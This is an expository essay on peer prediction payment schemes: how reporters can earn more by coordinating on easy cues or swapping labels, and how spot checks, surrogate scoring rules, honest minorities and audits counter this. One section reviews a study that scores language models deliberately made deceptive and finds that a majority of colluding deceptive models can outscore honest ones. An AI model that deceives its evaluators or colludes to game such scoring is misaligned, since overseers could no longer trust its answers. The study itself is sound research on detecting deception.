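
Suppose half of all essays are good. Two reporters each judge quality correctly 80 percent of the time if they read an essay, and their errors are independent. Half of the essays are long, and length has nothing to do with quality. The payer uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment for agreement beyond chance, with a stake of $1.

Two honest reporters agree on 68 percent of essays, and their labels on different essays match 50 percent of the time by chance, so they earn 18 cents on average. If both instead call long essays good and short ones bad, they agree on every essay, but their labels on different essays still match only half the time, so they earn 50 cents without reading anything.

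The payer sees two people who each say "good" half the time and never disagree. Two honest reporters would produce the same pattern if quality were as easy to see as length. She must therefore pay both pairs the same on average, and she can't treat perfect agreement as a sign of cheating unless she can rule out that quality is that easy to see.

Swapping the labels earns no more than honesty under this payment, which is one reason to think people won't bother. That reason doesn't apply to reporting length, which pays almost three times as much as honesty and takes less work. It is also less risky. If a reporter thinks her peer will report length with probability r and will otherwise be honest, she expects 0.18(1 − r) dollars from honesty and 0.5r dollars from reporting length. Length pays more once r exceeds 0.265, even if reading takes her no effort.

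The number of available cues gives honest reporters some protection. If a peer who gives up on honesty is equally likely to use any of four unrelated cues, a reporter who picks one of them gains only if r is above 0.59. But some cues are more obvious than others, and people who can talk to each other can agree on one.

The problem is worse if length is a clue to quality. Suppose it matches quality for 70 percent of essays. A reporter who goes by length then agrees with an honest peer on 62 percent of essays and earns 12 cents, only 6 cents less than if she had read them. If reading an essay costs her more than 6 cents, honesty is no longer an equilibrium. The payer can restore it by scaling up the payments, but that also raises what two reporters earn if they both use length.

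Other payments have the same weakness, although not for every cue:

| Average payment | Everyone is honest | Everyone reports a cue they see perfectly | Everyone reports a cue they see correctly 90 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreement beyond chance** | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| **Kong's determinant payment** | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| **Schoenebeck and Yu's payments, total for three people** | 0.07 | 0 | 0.13 |

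If everyone reports an essay's length, Schoenebeck and Yu's expert can see the length herself and predict the other reports without help, so the payments add up to zero. But if people sometimes misjudge the cue, as they might with the difficulty of the essay's vocabulary, each report gives the expert new information, and reporting the cue pays almost twice as much as reporting honestly.

### Why some cue always does at least as well

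Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that every detail-free mechanism has this problem in some setting. In that setting, honesty isn't *Pareto dominant*, meaning that at least one reporter would be paid more in another equilibrium.

The proof exchanges the roles of quality and cue. Take two kinds of signal that the mechanism can elicit, such as one that people see clearly and one that they often misjudge. If the clear signal pays more, reporters earn more by reporting the cue in a world where quality is hard to judge and the cue is clear. A payer could try to prevent this by paying more for the kind of agreement that people reach on a signal that is hard to judge. But then reporters would earn more from the cue in a world where quality is clear and the cue is hard to judge.

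The result is stronger if checking quality takes effort and seeing the cue does not. Suppose that reporters' views of the cue are related in exactly the same way as their views of quality. The two equilibria then have the same average payments under any mechanism, but honest reporters also spend effort checking quality, so everyone is better off when they all report the cue.

The second argument also holds when the payer knows how honest reports are distributed. If she knows that honest reporters disagree on 32 percent of essays, she will notice two people who never disagree. But suppose the cue is whether the opening sentence sounds confident, half of all essays have such an opening, and each reporter judges this correctly 80 percent of the time. Their reports then have exactly the distribution she expects from honest reporters.

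### Checking some of the items

The cue loses its value if the payer sometimes compares a report with something that depends on quality. In a large class, for example, a teaching assistant can mark a few of the essays that students grade for each other. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown call these marks trusted reports. They assume students don't know in advance which essays the assistant will mark, and that the marks are unbiased but may contain errors.

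Suppose the assistant always finds the true quality. On a checked essay, the payer uses the same payment as before, but with the assistant in place of the peer. An honest student agrees with the assistant on 80 percent of essays and earns 30 cents on average, while a student who goes by length earns nothing. If the payer checks a share p of essays and keeps paying for agreement with peers on the rest, honesty pays the group more than length when

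0.18(1 − p) + 0.30p > 0.50(1 − p).

The payer must therefore check more than 51.6 percent of the essays for honesty to pay more than going by length. Even then, going by length remains an equilibrium. A student will want to abandon it while everyone else still uses it only if the payer checks more than 62.5 percent. If she multiplies the stakes on checked essays by ten, honesty pays more than length once she checks 9.6 percent.

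She could also stop comparing students with each other and pay a flat fee for unchecked essays. A student then has nothing to gain from matching her peers, and if reading is free, any chance of a check makes honesty her best choice, whatever the others do. If reading an essay costs her 3 cents, the payer needs to check these shares:

| | Flat fee for unchecked essays | Peer prediction on unchecked essays |
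|---|---|---|
| **Equal stakes** | 10% | 56.5% |
| **Tenfold stakes on checked essays** | 1% | 10.5% |

Peer prediction increases the number of checks needed because it rewards students for following the group, and the checks must outweigh that reward. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove this more generally. Suppose that, when there are no checks and reporting takes no effort, reporting the cue is an equilibrium that rewards everyone more than honesty does. Then making honesty the best-rewarded equilibrium with peer prediction takes at least as many checks as making it a dominant strategy with a flat reward.

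They show that every detail-free mechanism they knew of meets this condition if the cue's values are equally common, provided that any mechanism asking for predictions uses a scoring rule that treats all labels alike. Such a cue is easy to find, since students could call an essay good whenever its title has an even number of letters. Schoenebeck and Yu's later mechanism is an exception if everyone sees the cue perfectly, because reporting the cue then earns nothing.

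If the payer only needs honesty to be one of the equilibria, paying for agreement beyond chance requires no checks in the example, because an honest student with an honest peer earns 18 cents for 3 cents' worth of reading. A flat fee still requires her to check 10 percent. So peer prediction requires fewer checks than a flat fee if the payer trusts her reporters not to coordinate, and more if she doesn't.

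Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown also assume that the payer doesn't mind how much she pays, which is reasonable for grades or points. With high stakes and few checks, a student's result depends heavily on luck. The assistant doesn't have to be perfect. If she is right 90 percent of the time, an honest student earns 24 cents on a checked essay instead of 30, so the payer using a flat fee must check 12.5 percent of essays instead of 10. If length matches quality for 70 percent of essays, a perfect assistant must check 30 percent, because students who go by length now earn 20 cents on the essays she checks.

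Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown report that a grading system with checks and a flat reward worked well over three years in a large class. They also describe a scheme by de Alfaro and others that combines checks with peer prediction and arranges students in layers. The teachers check the top layer, so students in it have reason to be honest whatever the others do. This gives the next layer reason to be honest too, and so on down. Honesty is then the only equilibrium, but each student must know which layer she is in.

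### What people do when their pay depends on each other

The candy experiment by Gao and colleagues (a different team with the same first author) shows how readily people coordinate. In one version, each of three players earned $1.50 per round for naming the same candy as a randomly chosen other player, and $0.10 otherwise. Players would earn the same if they all said "M&M's" every round or all said "gummy bears", so the researchers hoped that players who couldn't talk would fail to settle on either.

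By the end, all the players were always saying "gummy bears" in 36 percent of games, while fewer than 4 percent of games had reached the honest equilibrium. Everyone knew from the instructions that 55 percent of the candies were gummy bears, though this did not reveal which candy anyone had in a particular round. In the exit survey, players explained that they had deliberately used the higher share of gummy bears to coordinate.

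When the payments favoured M&M's, the share of games in which everyone always said "M&M's" rose from 8 to about 46 percent. None of the 206 games with repaired payments reached the honest equilibrium, although 16 to 20 percent of individual players were honest throughout. Among players who received fixed pay and played alone, two thirds were honest throughout.

Players in this experiment didn't have to work for their signals, which favours fixed pay. Lehmann describes an experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee in which people did have to work. They had to guess which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the real one, and could draw a marble from the real box if they first completed an extra task. One group received fixed pay, another placed bets whose value depended on other people's choices, and a third bet on the truth. The group that bet on other people's choices did more extra tasks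 than the group with fixed pay, but fewer than the group that bet on the truth. So payments based on peers can make people work, at least when they have no easier way to agree.

Some evidence also comes from classrooms and online work. Radanovic and colleagues gave students extra credit for grading each other's quizzes, with more credit for matching a peer when the shared answer was rare. These students graded slightly but significantly better than those under simpler reward schemes. Timko and colleagues found a similar improvement in what online workers reported about themselves. Lehmann doubts that the participants in either study understood how the rewards worked, so it is hard to know why their answers improved.

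Most tests of the Bayesian Truth Serum have a similar problem, because researchers usually tell people that honest answers will earn them the most without explaining how the scores work. Lehmann calls this the *intimidation method* and notes that it would work equally well with no mechanism behind it, as long as people believe the claim. In a study by Weaver and Prelec, people gave away 44 percent of their earnings when the donation was real. People who were only asked what they would give said 77 percent, but a group that was also promised more money for honesty said 47 percent. In a study by Barrage and Lee, 40 percent of students voted for a real donation and 81 percent for a hypothetical one, and the promise lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66 percent.

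Such a promise might stop people from looking for a cue, but people who see their scores could learn that the promise isn't always true. In another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, people saw their scores without being promised anything, and they claimed to recognise fewer made-up names as the survey went on. Lehmann regards this as weak evidence that the scores themselves encourage honesty. He finds only sparse and generally weak evidence for the mechanisms he reviews, and he doesn't yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. He thinks a mechanism should be judged by whether it produces more accurate answers than simply asking people, which often works well.

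### Paying students who grade each other

Students grading each other's essays could easily rely on shared cues such as length and spelling, which they can judge in seconds. The reward for reading more carefully may also be small. Shnayder and Parkes (2016), in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, simulated several mechanisms on three million peer grades from the online course platform edX. Effort increased a student's reward relatively little under all of them, because even students who made an effort often disagreed.

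In a course, the rewards also have to be fair. In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022) ask whether students who grade more accurately receive higher rewards within a single course, not just on average over many hypothetical ones. They simulated classes of 500 students who each graded four pieces of work on each of up to 15 assignments. The students differed in leniency and effort but reported honestly. The researchers then compared each student's total reward with how far her grades were from the true ones.

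A simple baseline, which pays each student according to how close her grade is to the average of the four grades for the same work, ranked the graders very well. Most peer prediction mechanisms ranked them much less accurately. The best of these mechanisms used a statistical model to estimate each student's leniency and reliability. Kong's determinant payment would have given every student zero unless the researchers changed the setting, so they left it out of the main comparison.

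The pattern was similar in real grades from four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University, each with 49 to 94 students and 1,586 to 4,080 peer grades. The baseline and a version of it that used the statistical model were again among the best, but the baseline is easy to exploit. In a class where the average grade is 7, a student who thinks a piece of work deserves 3 can move up the ranking by saying 5, since other students' grades will probably be closer to the average. One of the mutual-information payments that used the statistical model gave almost no reward for any of the dishonest strategies in the simulation.

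None of those strategies uses a shared cue, which Burrell and Schoenebeck leave for future work. A payment that ranks honest graders accurately can still fail if most of the class grades by length. The average grade then reflects length, and a student who reads carefully appears to be the worst grader. The real grades can't show whether students would grade this way, because the students gave them under the course's own rules, before the researchers applied any of the payments. Lehmann makes the same criticism of similar tests of forecasting mechanisms, because a mechanism is meant to change what people do.

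### Scoring language models by their answers

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models without known correct answers. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model serves as the expert in Schoenebeck and Yu's mechanism. Each model's score is the amount by which its answer raises the log probability that the expert assigns to another model's answer. The expert can be much smaller than the models it helps to evaluate.

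The first theorem assumes all the models, including the expert, have a common prior. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher reward. The second theorem allows the priors to differ, as long as they are drawn independently from one population and don't differ too much. With enough participants and experts, a model can gain very little by being dishonest while the others are honest.

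Both theorems assume that each model has one private answer and deceives by applying a rule that changes it into another. They therefore don't cover models that ignore their private answers and respond to some easy feature of the question instead. Qiu and colleagues also state that the theorems don't cover collusion.

The experiments used models from 2023 and 2024 and 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas. In one, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour) to give deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores over those with low scores. It regained most of the accuracy it had lost, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the direct judgements of a model with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

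In another test, two copies of the same model answered each question, one told to be honest and the other told to deceive. The honest copy received the higher score on 44 to 81 percent of questions, depending on which models the researchers combined. Small experts often detected deception by much larger models. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert can't work out the answer itself, so it relies more on what it reads, and a misleading answer makes its predictions worse than it would a stronger expert's.

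The scores were less closely related to whether answers were correct. The correlation was 0.19 with an expert of half a billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues point out that such correlations are low partly because an answer is either right or wrong while a score can take any value. When they compared average scores with average accuracy by subject area, the correlation was 0.50. It was about 0.80 within mathematics, but 0.02 within the humanities and −0.56 within general knowledge.

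They also varied how many of four models were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive model scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive models scored higher. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest models still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. With this smaller expert, if one model switched to deception while the others stayed the same, its score generally fell, however many of the others were deceptive.

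Qiu and colleagues mixed equal numbers of honest and deceptive models from three families to check that the scores didn't just reward similarity to an honest majority. Small experts again did well, including against a model that had learned, through ordinary training on human feedback, to mislead people. But these tests measure whether the scores can distinguish deceptive models from honest ones. A model that sincerely repeats a common misconception counts as honest, and as we have seen, models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

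The scoring formula gives shared mistakes the same credit as correct answers. Suppose three of four models give the same wrong answer, and seeing it from one of them raises the expert's probability for that answer from 0.2 to 0.6. That model gains 1.10 points for each of the other two. If seeing the correct answer lowers that probability to 0.1, the model that answered correctly loses 0.69 points for each of the three. Qiu and colleagues argue that a better-informed model can help the expert predict other models' mistakes, as someone who solves a hard problem can often guess where others will go wrong. This works only if the expert can infer the likely mistake from the correct answer.

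The comparison with correct answers would reflect some of the harm from shared errors, but it would mix that harm with everything else that affects the scores. A direct test would look separately at questions that most of the models get wrong in the same way. These experiments also didn't give the models an easy cue and a reason to agree on it. In the training experiment, the researchers scored all the answers before training began, so the model could learn to prefer some of those answers to others, but it couldn't try out a cue and see whether its score went up.

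## What outside information is enough to settle which answer is honest?

Finding out whether reporters have swapped the labels takes far fewer checks than stopping students from grading by length, which may require a teaching assistant to mark many essays. Honest reporters and swappers can hand in the same reports, but the true labels would be opposite in the two cases. If the payer knows the true label of even one item, she has some evidence about which case she is in.

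### A few checked labels

Suppose reporters judge both good and bad items correctly 80 percent of the time, and either all of them report honestly or all of them swap the labels "good" and "bad". The payer learns the true labels of n randomly chosen items and compares them with one reporter's labels. If more than half match, she keeps all the reports. Otherwise she swaps the labels in all of them.

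*Hoeffding's inequality* limits the probability that an average of independent observations falls far from its expected value. For an honest reporter, the probability that the share of matches drops from the expected 80 percent to 50 percent or less is at most

exp(−2n × 0.3²) = exp(−0.18n).

With 26 items, this bound is 0.0093, so the payer chooses wrongly less than 1 percent of the time. The exact probability is lower, about 0.06 percent, and 13 items would be enough to bring it below 1 percent.

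The payer needs no more checks for a million labels than for a thousand, provided that swappers swap on every item and don't know which items she will check. She needs more if reporters are less accurate. The same bound gives 231 checks for reporters who are right 60 percent of the time and 922 for those who are right 55 percent.

She can also use the checks to set pay. In the essay example, honest reporters and swappers both earn 18 cents per essay for agreement beyond chance. If she pays only reporters whose labels are correct on most of the 26 checked essays, swappers will earn almost nothing, while honest reporters' pay will barely change.

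There are k! ways to assign names to k labels, which is 120 for five labels and more than 3.6 million for ten. The number of checks needed grows much more slowly, because each checked item rules out many assignments. If reporters never made mistakes, checking one item from each of k − 1 labels would settle all the names. Rare labels can still require many checks. If one photograph in a hundred shows a leopard, the payer must draw 459 at random to have a 99 percent chance of finding one. She can reduce the number of checks by drawing some photographs from each group that the reporters have given the same name.

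Checking a few items doesn't solve the problem of signals that lead to the same beliefs. Consider again the expert who can tell excellent items from good ones, while her peers can't. If she calls both kinds "good", the checks will show that some of her "good" items are excellent, but not which of the unchecked ones are. The payer can undo a swap, which changes only the names of the labels, but can't recover a distinction the expert didn't report. The payer therefore has to give her a reason to label the two kinds differently.

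To do that, the payer must make the expert's pay for each item depend on something that differs between excellent and good items, such as a possible check of that item. With 26 checks among 10,000 items, each item has a 0.26 percent chance of being checked. If she wants the right label to be worth ten cents more on average than the wrong one, the right label must earn about $38 more on a checked item. A small number of checks is therefore enough to find the right names but may be too few to motivate careful work.

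### Correcting for known error rates

Sometimes the payer has no true labels but does have an imperfect stand-in for them, such as a cheap test. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2020) shows how she can use the stand-in to pay forecasters, on average, what she would pay if she knew the truth. To do this, she must know the stand-in's error rates, and its errors must be unrelated to the forecasters' errors.

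As before, let a be the probability of a "good" result for a bad item, and b the probability of a "good" result for a good item. Let S(good) and S(bad) be what a strictly proper scoring rule would pay for a forecast if the item turned out to be good or bad. When the stand-in is "good", the payer pays

[(1 − a) × S(good) − (1 − b) × S(bad)] / (b − a),

and when it is "bad", she pays

[b × S(bad) − a × S(good)] / (b − a).

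If the item is good, the forecaster receives the first amount with probability b and the second with probability 1 − b. In the average, the S(bad) terms cancel, and S(good) is multiplied by

[b(1 − a) − (1 − b)a] / (b − a) = 1.

She therefore earns S(good) on average for a good item, and the same calculation gives S(bad) for a bad one.

For example, a forecast of 0.7 earns 0.91 under the squared-error score if the item is good and 0.51 if it is bad. If the stand-in is right 80 percent of the time, the corrected payments are 1.04 for a "good" result and 0.38 for a "bad" one. These payments still average 0.91 for good items and 0.51 for bad ones.

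The correction makes pay more variable because it divides the difference between the two payments by b − a, the stand-in's gap. In the example, this raises the difference from 0.40 to 0.67. If the stand-in were right only 55 percent of the time, the difference would be 4.

The stand-in can also be a peer's report. Suppose the peer judges 80 percent of items correctly but swaps the labels when he reports. He says "good" about 20 percent of good items and 80 percent of bad ones, so b − a is −0.6 instead of 0.6. If the payer uses his actual rates, the formula still works and treats his "good" as "bad". If she uses an honest peer's rates, she scores forecasts against the opposite of the truth, and a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 gets the best expected score by reporting 0.3.

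### Finding the right sign

Liu and colleagues also consider a payer who doesn't know her reporters' error rates. She estimates them from how often one, two and three randomly chosen peers say "good" about the same item. As in the earlier calculation for three reporters, this determines the two rates but not which one belongs to good items. For example, if 70 percent of items are good and honest peers are right 80 percent of the time, the rates are 0.2 and 0.8. Peers say "good" 62 percent of the time overall, which is closer to 0.8 than to 0.2, so the rate of 0.8 must belong to the more common kind of item. Liu and colleagues therefore assume the payer knows whether good items make up more or less than half of the total, which fixes the sign of b − a. Their example is a journal whose replication rate is unknown, although people may know whether more than half of its studies replicate.

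If everyone swaps, peers say "good" about 38 percent of items. The payer again finds rates of 0.2 and 0.8. Because 0.38 is closer to 0.2, a payer who knows that most items are good concludes that b is 0.2 and a is 0.8, and she treats a report of "good" as evidence that the item is bad. A forecaster who believes 0.7 then expects a payment of 0.79 if she is honest and 0.63 if she reports 0.3, just as she would if her peers were honest. With enough items and peers, honesty is the forecaster's best choice whatever strategies the others use, as long as their reports contain some information about the items.

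Assuming that honest reporters do better than chance wouldn't settle whether reports are honest or swapped. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018), an earlier version of the work, uses the fact that a signal makes the label it names more likely exactly when its two error rates add up to less than 1, but swappers can have such signals too. When 70 percent of items are good, honest reporters produce the same data as swappers do when 30 percent are good, and both groups see the items equally well. To tell them apart, the payer has to know something about the items or about the reports themselves.

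If most items are good but the payer thinks most are bad, she reads honest reports backwards, and every forecaster earns the most by reversing their forecast. This mistake is easy to make when the share of good items is close to half. Liu and Chen suggest changing the share by adding items whose labels the payer already knows, but a payer who has such items could instead compare their known labels with the reports. By Hoeffding's bound, if 70 percent of items are good, she would need to check 58 to be 99 percent sure that most are good, compared with 26 to find out whether the reporters swapped the labels.

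Like Dawid and Skene's model, the method assumes independent errors. A payer who knows that most essays are good will mistake the students' reports for the truth if most essays are long and all the students grade by length. She will then reward them for predicting length.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 sets of human forecasts, where it measured forecasters' true accuracy better than other peer prediction methods. *Replication Markets* (2020) applies the method to forecasts of whether scientific studies will replicate. As with the real peer grades, existing forecasts can't show how the payments would change what people report.

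### A small chance of honesty

The proof that honesty can't always pay more than relabelling assumes that reporters care only about money. A reporter who dislikes lying has different incentives when she is honest than when she relabels, even if the payer sees the same reports in both cases. *Unique Information Elicitation* (Matsushima and Noda, 2020) shows that a payer may need only a little of this dislike to get honest reports.

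In their model, every reporter knows the right answer for certain, but the payer doesn't. Each reporter states a probability for every possible answer, and the payer fines her the squared differences between her probabilities and those of the others. Selfish reporters care only about the fine, so each does best by stating the average of the probabilities she expects the others to state. If it is common knowledge that everyone is selfish, any lie is an equilibrium if they all tell it.

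An honest reporter also cares about money, but lying costs her something too. Let m be the probability she gives to the truth, and suppose this cost is λ(1 − m), where λ can be as small as one likes. If she expects her only peer to say r, she wants to minimise

(m − r)² + λ(1 − m).

Her best choice is the smaller of r + λ/2 and 1, so she goes slightly further towards the truth than she expects her peer to.

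Matsushima and Noda prove that telling the truth is the only equilibrium if and only if it is never common knowledge that all reporters are selfish. This condition can hold even if all the reporters are selfish and each knows that the others are, as long as at some level of their beliefs about each other's beliefs, they can't rule out that someone is honest.

Suppose there are three types of reporter:

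| Type | What she thinks her peer is |
|---|---|
| **Honest** | Certainly type A |
| **Type A, selfish** | Honest with probability 0.1, type B with probability 0.9 |
| **Type B, selfish** | Type A or type B with equal probability |

Two type B reporters each know the other is selfish. But each thinks the other may be type A, and a type A reporter thinks her peer may be honest. In equilibrium, type B's report is the average of type A's and type B's reports, so it must equal type A's. Type A's report is the average of her own and the honest type's, so those two must also be equal. But the honest type wants to give the truth a higher probability than type A does, so their reports can be equal only if everyone already gives the truth a probability of 1.

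The general proof starts with the reporter who gives the truth the lowest probability. If that probability is below 1, she can't be honest, because an honest reporter would give the truth a higher probability than she expects the others to give. A selfish reporter states the average she expects, so she can give the lowest probability only if she is sure that everyone else gives it too. She is then sure that the others are selfish, that they are sure of the same thing, and so on. That would make it common knowledge that everyone is selfish, which contradicts the assumption.

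The payer doesn't have to know who is honest, how likely honesty is or how strong it is. The theorem shows that no lie is stable, but the incentive to move away from one can be tiny, so people who start with a lie might take very long to leave it. Suppose λ is two cents, the payer multiplies the squared difference by $1, and everyone gives the truth a probability of 0. If the honest type moves to 0.01, type A does best by moving to 0.001, which gains her a ten-thousandth of a cent. If all three types kept responding to each other's latest reports, the average report would take almost 2,900 rounds to get close to 1. Larger fines would make this slower, because the honest type would take smaller steps.

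Matsushima and Noda cite an analysis by Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond of 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants, who gave up a large part of what they could have gained by lying. The candy experiment shows that under some payment rules, having some honest people in a population isn't enough. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the experiment used different payments.

Other motives could also interfere. In the example, if more people enjoyed lying than disliked it, and both groups felt equally strongly, those who enjoyed it would pull everyone towards the lie. In *Epistemological Mechanism Design*, a revised version of the paper, Matsushima and Noda (2020) expect reports to end up close to the truth as long as honesty is the more important motive. They advise payers to recruit people from varied backgrounds who have little to do with the payer's purpose.

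### Honest reporters who don't know the answer

The simple fine for disagreement can fail when labellers have only a private signal, as they usually do. In an example from Matsushima and Noda, a selfish reporter's signal doesn't change her belief about what an honest peer will report. All selfish reporters can then give the same number whatever they saw, even though some peers may be honest.

The revised paper solves the problem for two labels, provided that each reporter thinks her peer more likely than not saw the same thing she did, whatever she saw. This is true in the running example, where she gives a match a probability of 0.769 after seeing good and 0.571 after seeing bad. Each reporter submits several numbers at once, each between 0 (for "bad") and 1 (for "good"). The payer fines her for the squared distance between her first number and 0.5, so a selfish reporter submits 0.5, while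 an honest one submits a number slightly closer to what she saw.

The payer compares each later number with the peer's previous one. She rounds the peer's number up to 1 if it is above 0.5 and down to 0 if it is below, but leaves it alone if it is exactly 0.5. With the three types above, the selfish reporters do best to give these numbers:

| | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
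| **Type A, saw good** | 0.5 | 0.527 | 0.527 |
| **Type A, saw bad** | 0.5 | 0.493 | 0.493 |
| **Type B, saw good** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.635 |
| **Type B, saw bad** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.464 |

Every reporter has revealed her signal by the third number. Rounding makes even an honest reporter's slightest lean count in full, so honesty doesn't need thousands of rounds to spread. Revealing signals in this way is the only equilibrium, which rules out the joint swap as an equilibrium.

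*Honesty and Epistemological Implementation of Social Choice Functions with Asymmetric Information* (Matsushima, 2022) extends the result to more than two labels under a condition called *information diversity*, which requires that no two signals change a reporter's beliefs about a peer in the same direction. This excludes the expert whose beliefs are the same after seeing an excellent item and a good one. It even excludes any expert with three signals whose peer has only two, since the peer's probability of saying "good" can only go up or down. The payer also needs to know how common each signal is, because the set of allowed answers depends on it.

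Reporters may also care about what the payer does with their answers, like the referees who all want strong papers to fail. *Epistemological Implementation of Social Choice Functions* (Matsushima, 2021) shows that if at least three reporters know the right answer, the payer can act on it in any way she likes and still make honesty the only equilibrium, even with very small payments. The payer asks for the answer many times at once, gives each answer only a small influence on her decision, and fines whoever first departs from an answer they gave earlier. A single lie then changes the decision too little to be worth the fine. But referees rarely know for certain which papers are good, so this result doesn't cover most panels.

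### Auditing people who report on themselves

Small doubts about others' selfishness help little when there are no other reports to compare one with. In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) consider students who all want high grades and who report their own scores on a take-home exam. The teacher can learn some students' true scores by calling them in to retake the exam.

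Meir and colleagues require that honesty be a dominant strategy and that an honest student never receive less than her true score. The teacher wants to check few students and keep the *bias* small, which is the average amount by which honest students' grades exceed their true scores.

The solution uses a cutoff. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the cutoff is 0.5. A student who reports 0.5 or less receives 0.5 without a check. A student who reports more receives the score she reports, unless the teacher catches her lying and gives her 0. The teacher checks a report of 0.8 with probability 0.3/0.8, or 37.5 percent. A student who falsely reports 0.8 therefore expects 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, which she could have received without lying.

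In general, if the cutoff is c and a liar's grade can go as low as −f, the teacher checks a report t above the cutoff with probability (t − c)/(t + f). If students' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the trade-off is:

| Cutoff | Average bias | Share checked if liars get 0 | Share checked if liars get −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 100% | 30.7% |
| **0.25** | 0.031 | 40.3% | 16.2% |
| **0.50** | 0.125 | 15.3% | 6.8% |
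| **0.75** | 0.281 | 3.4% | 1.6% |

Meir and colleagues prove that no other scheme meeting their requirements can have both less bias and less checking than a cutoff scheme. Let c be the most that a liar can expect under some scheme. Honest students must then receive at least c, which creates at least as much bias as a cutoff of c does. To keep liars from expecting more than c, the teacher must also check every report above c at least as often as the cutoff scheme does. If liars can't get less than 0 and some students have a true score of 0, the teacher can eliminate bias only by checking everyone. With the actual distribution of scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, she could keep the average bias below 5 percent of the grade by checking 20 percent of students.

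These figures assume that a retake reveals the true score exactly. If students have good and bad days, the cutoff scheme would punish some honest ones. Meir and colleagues therefore use a scoring rule. A student who reports t faces a check with probability t. She receives t + 0.25 if there is no check, and 2s − 0.75 if she retakes the exam and scores s. If her average score is m, she expects

(1 − t)(t + 0.25) + t(2m − 0.75) = 0.25 + 2mt − t²,

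which is highest when t equals m. With evenly spread scores, the teacher checks half the students and the average bias is 0.083. With exact retakes, she could achieve the same bias by checking 23 percent, and she wouldn't need negative grades.

A payer could use this second scheme to ask labellers how accurate they are, since one item with a known label serves as a very noisy retake. A labeller who is right 80 percent of the time expects 0.89 if she says so. If she swaps her labels, she is right 20 percent of the time and expects 0.29 for reporting that accuracy, or −0.07 for claiming 80 percent. She therefore does best by not swapping and by stating her accuracy honestly.

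### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | What the payer needs | Cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Checking a few labels** | True labels for randomly chosen items | 26 checks if reporters are right 80 percent of the time | Reporters may merge labels or use a cue related to quality |
| **Known error rates** | A stand-in for the truth with independent errors | More variable pay | The rates may be wrong or change |
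| **Estimated error rates** | Many items, independent errors, and knowledge of which label is more common | At least three reports per item | Reporters may share a cue, and a mistake about the common label rewards lying |
| **Some honest reporters** | No common knowledge that everyone is selfish | Small payments, but several answers from each person if signals are private | Incentives may be too weak, or other motives stronger |
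| **Audits** | A way to measure a person's true score | Many checks, inflated grades or large fines | Noisy checks require more checking and negative grades |

How long the information stays useful also matters. Checking one batch shows how reporters labelled it but doesn't guarantee that they will label the next one the same way, so the payer has to keep checking. If she knows that most items are good, that remains true when reporters change their strategies, but it may stop being true if the mix of items changes.
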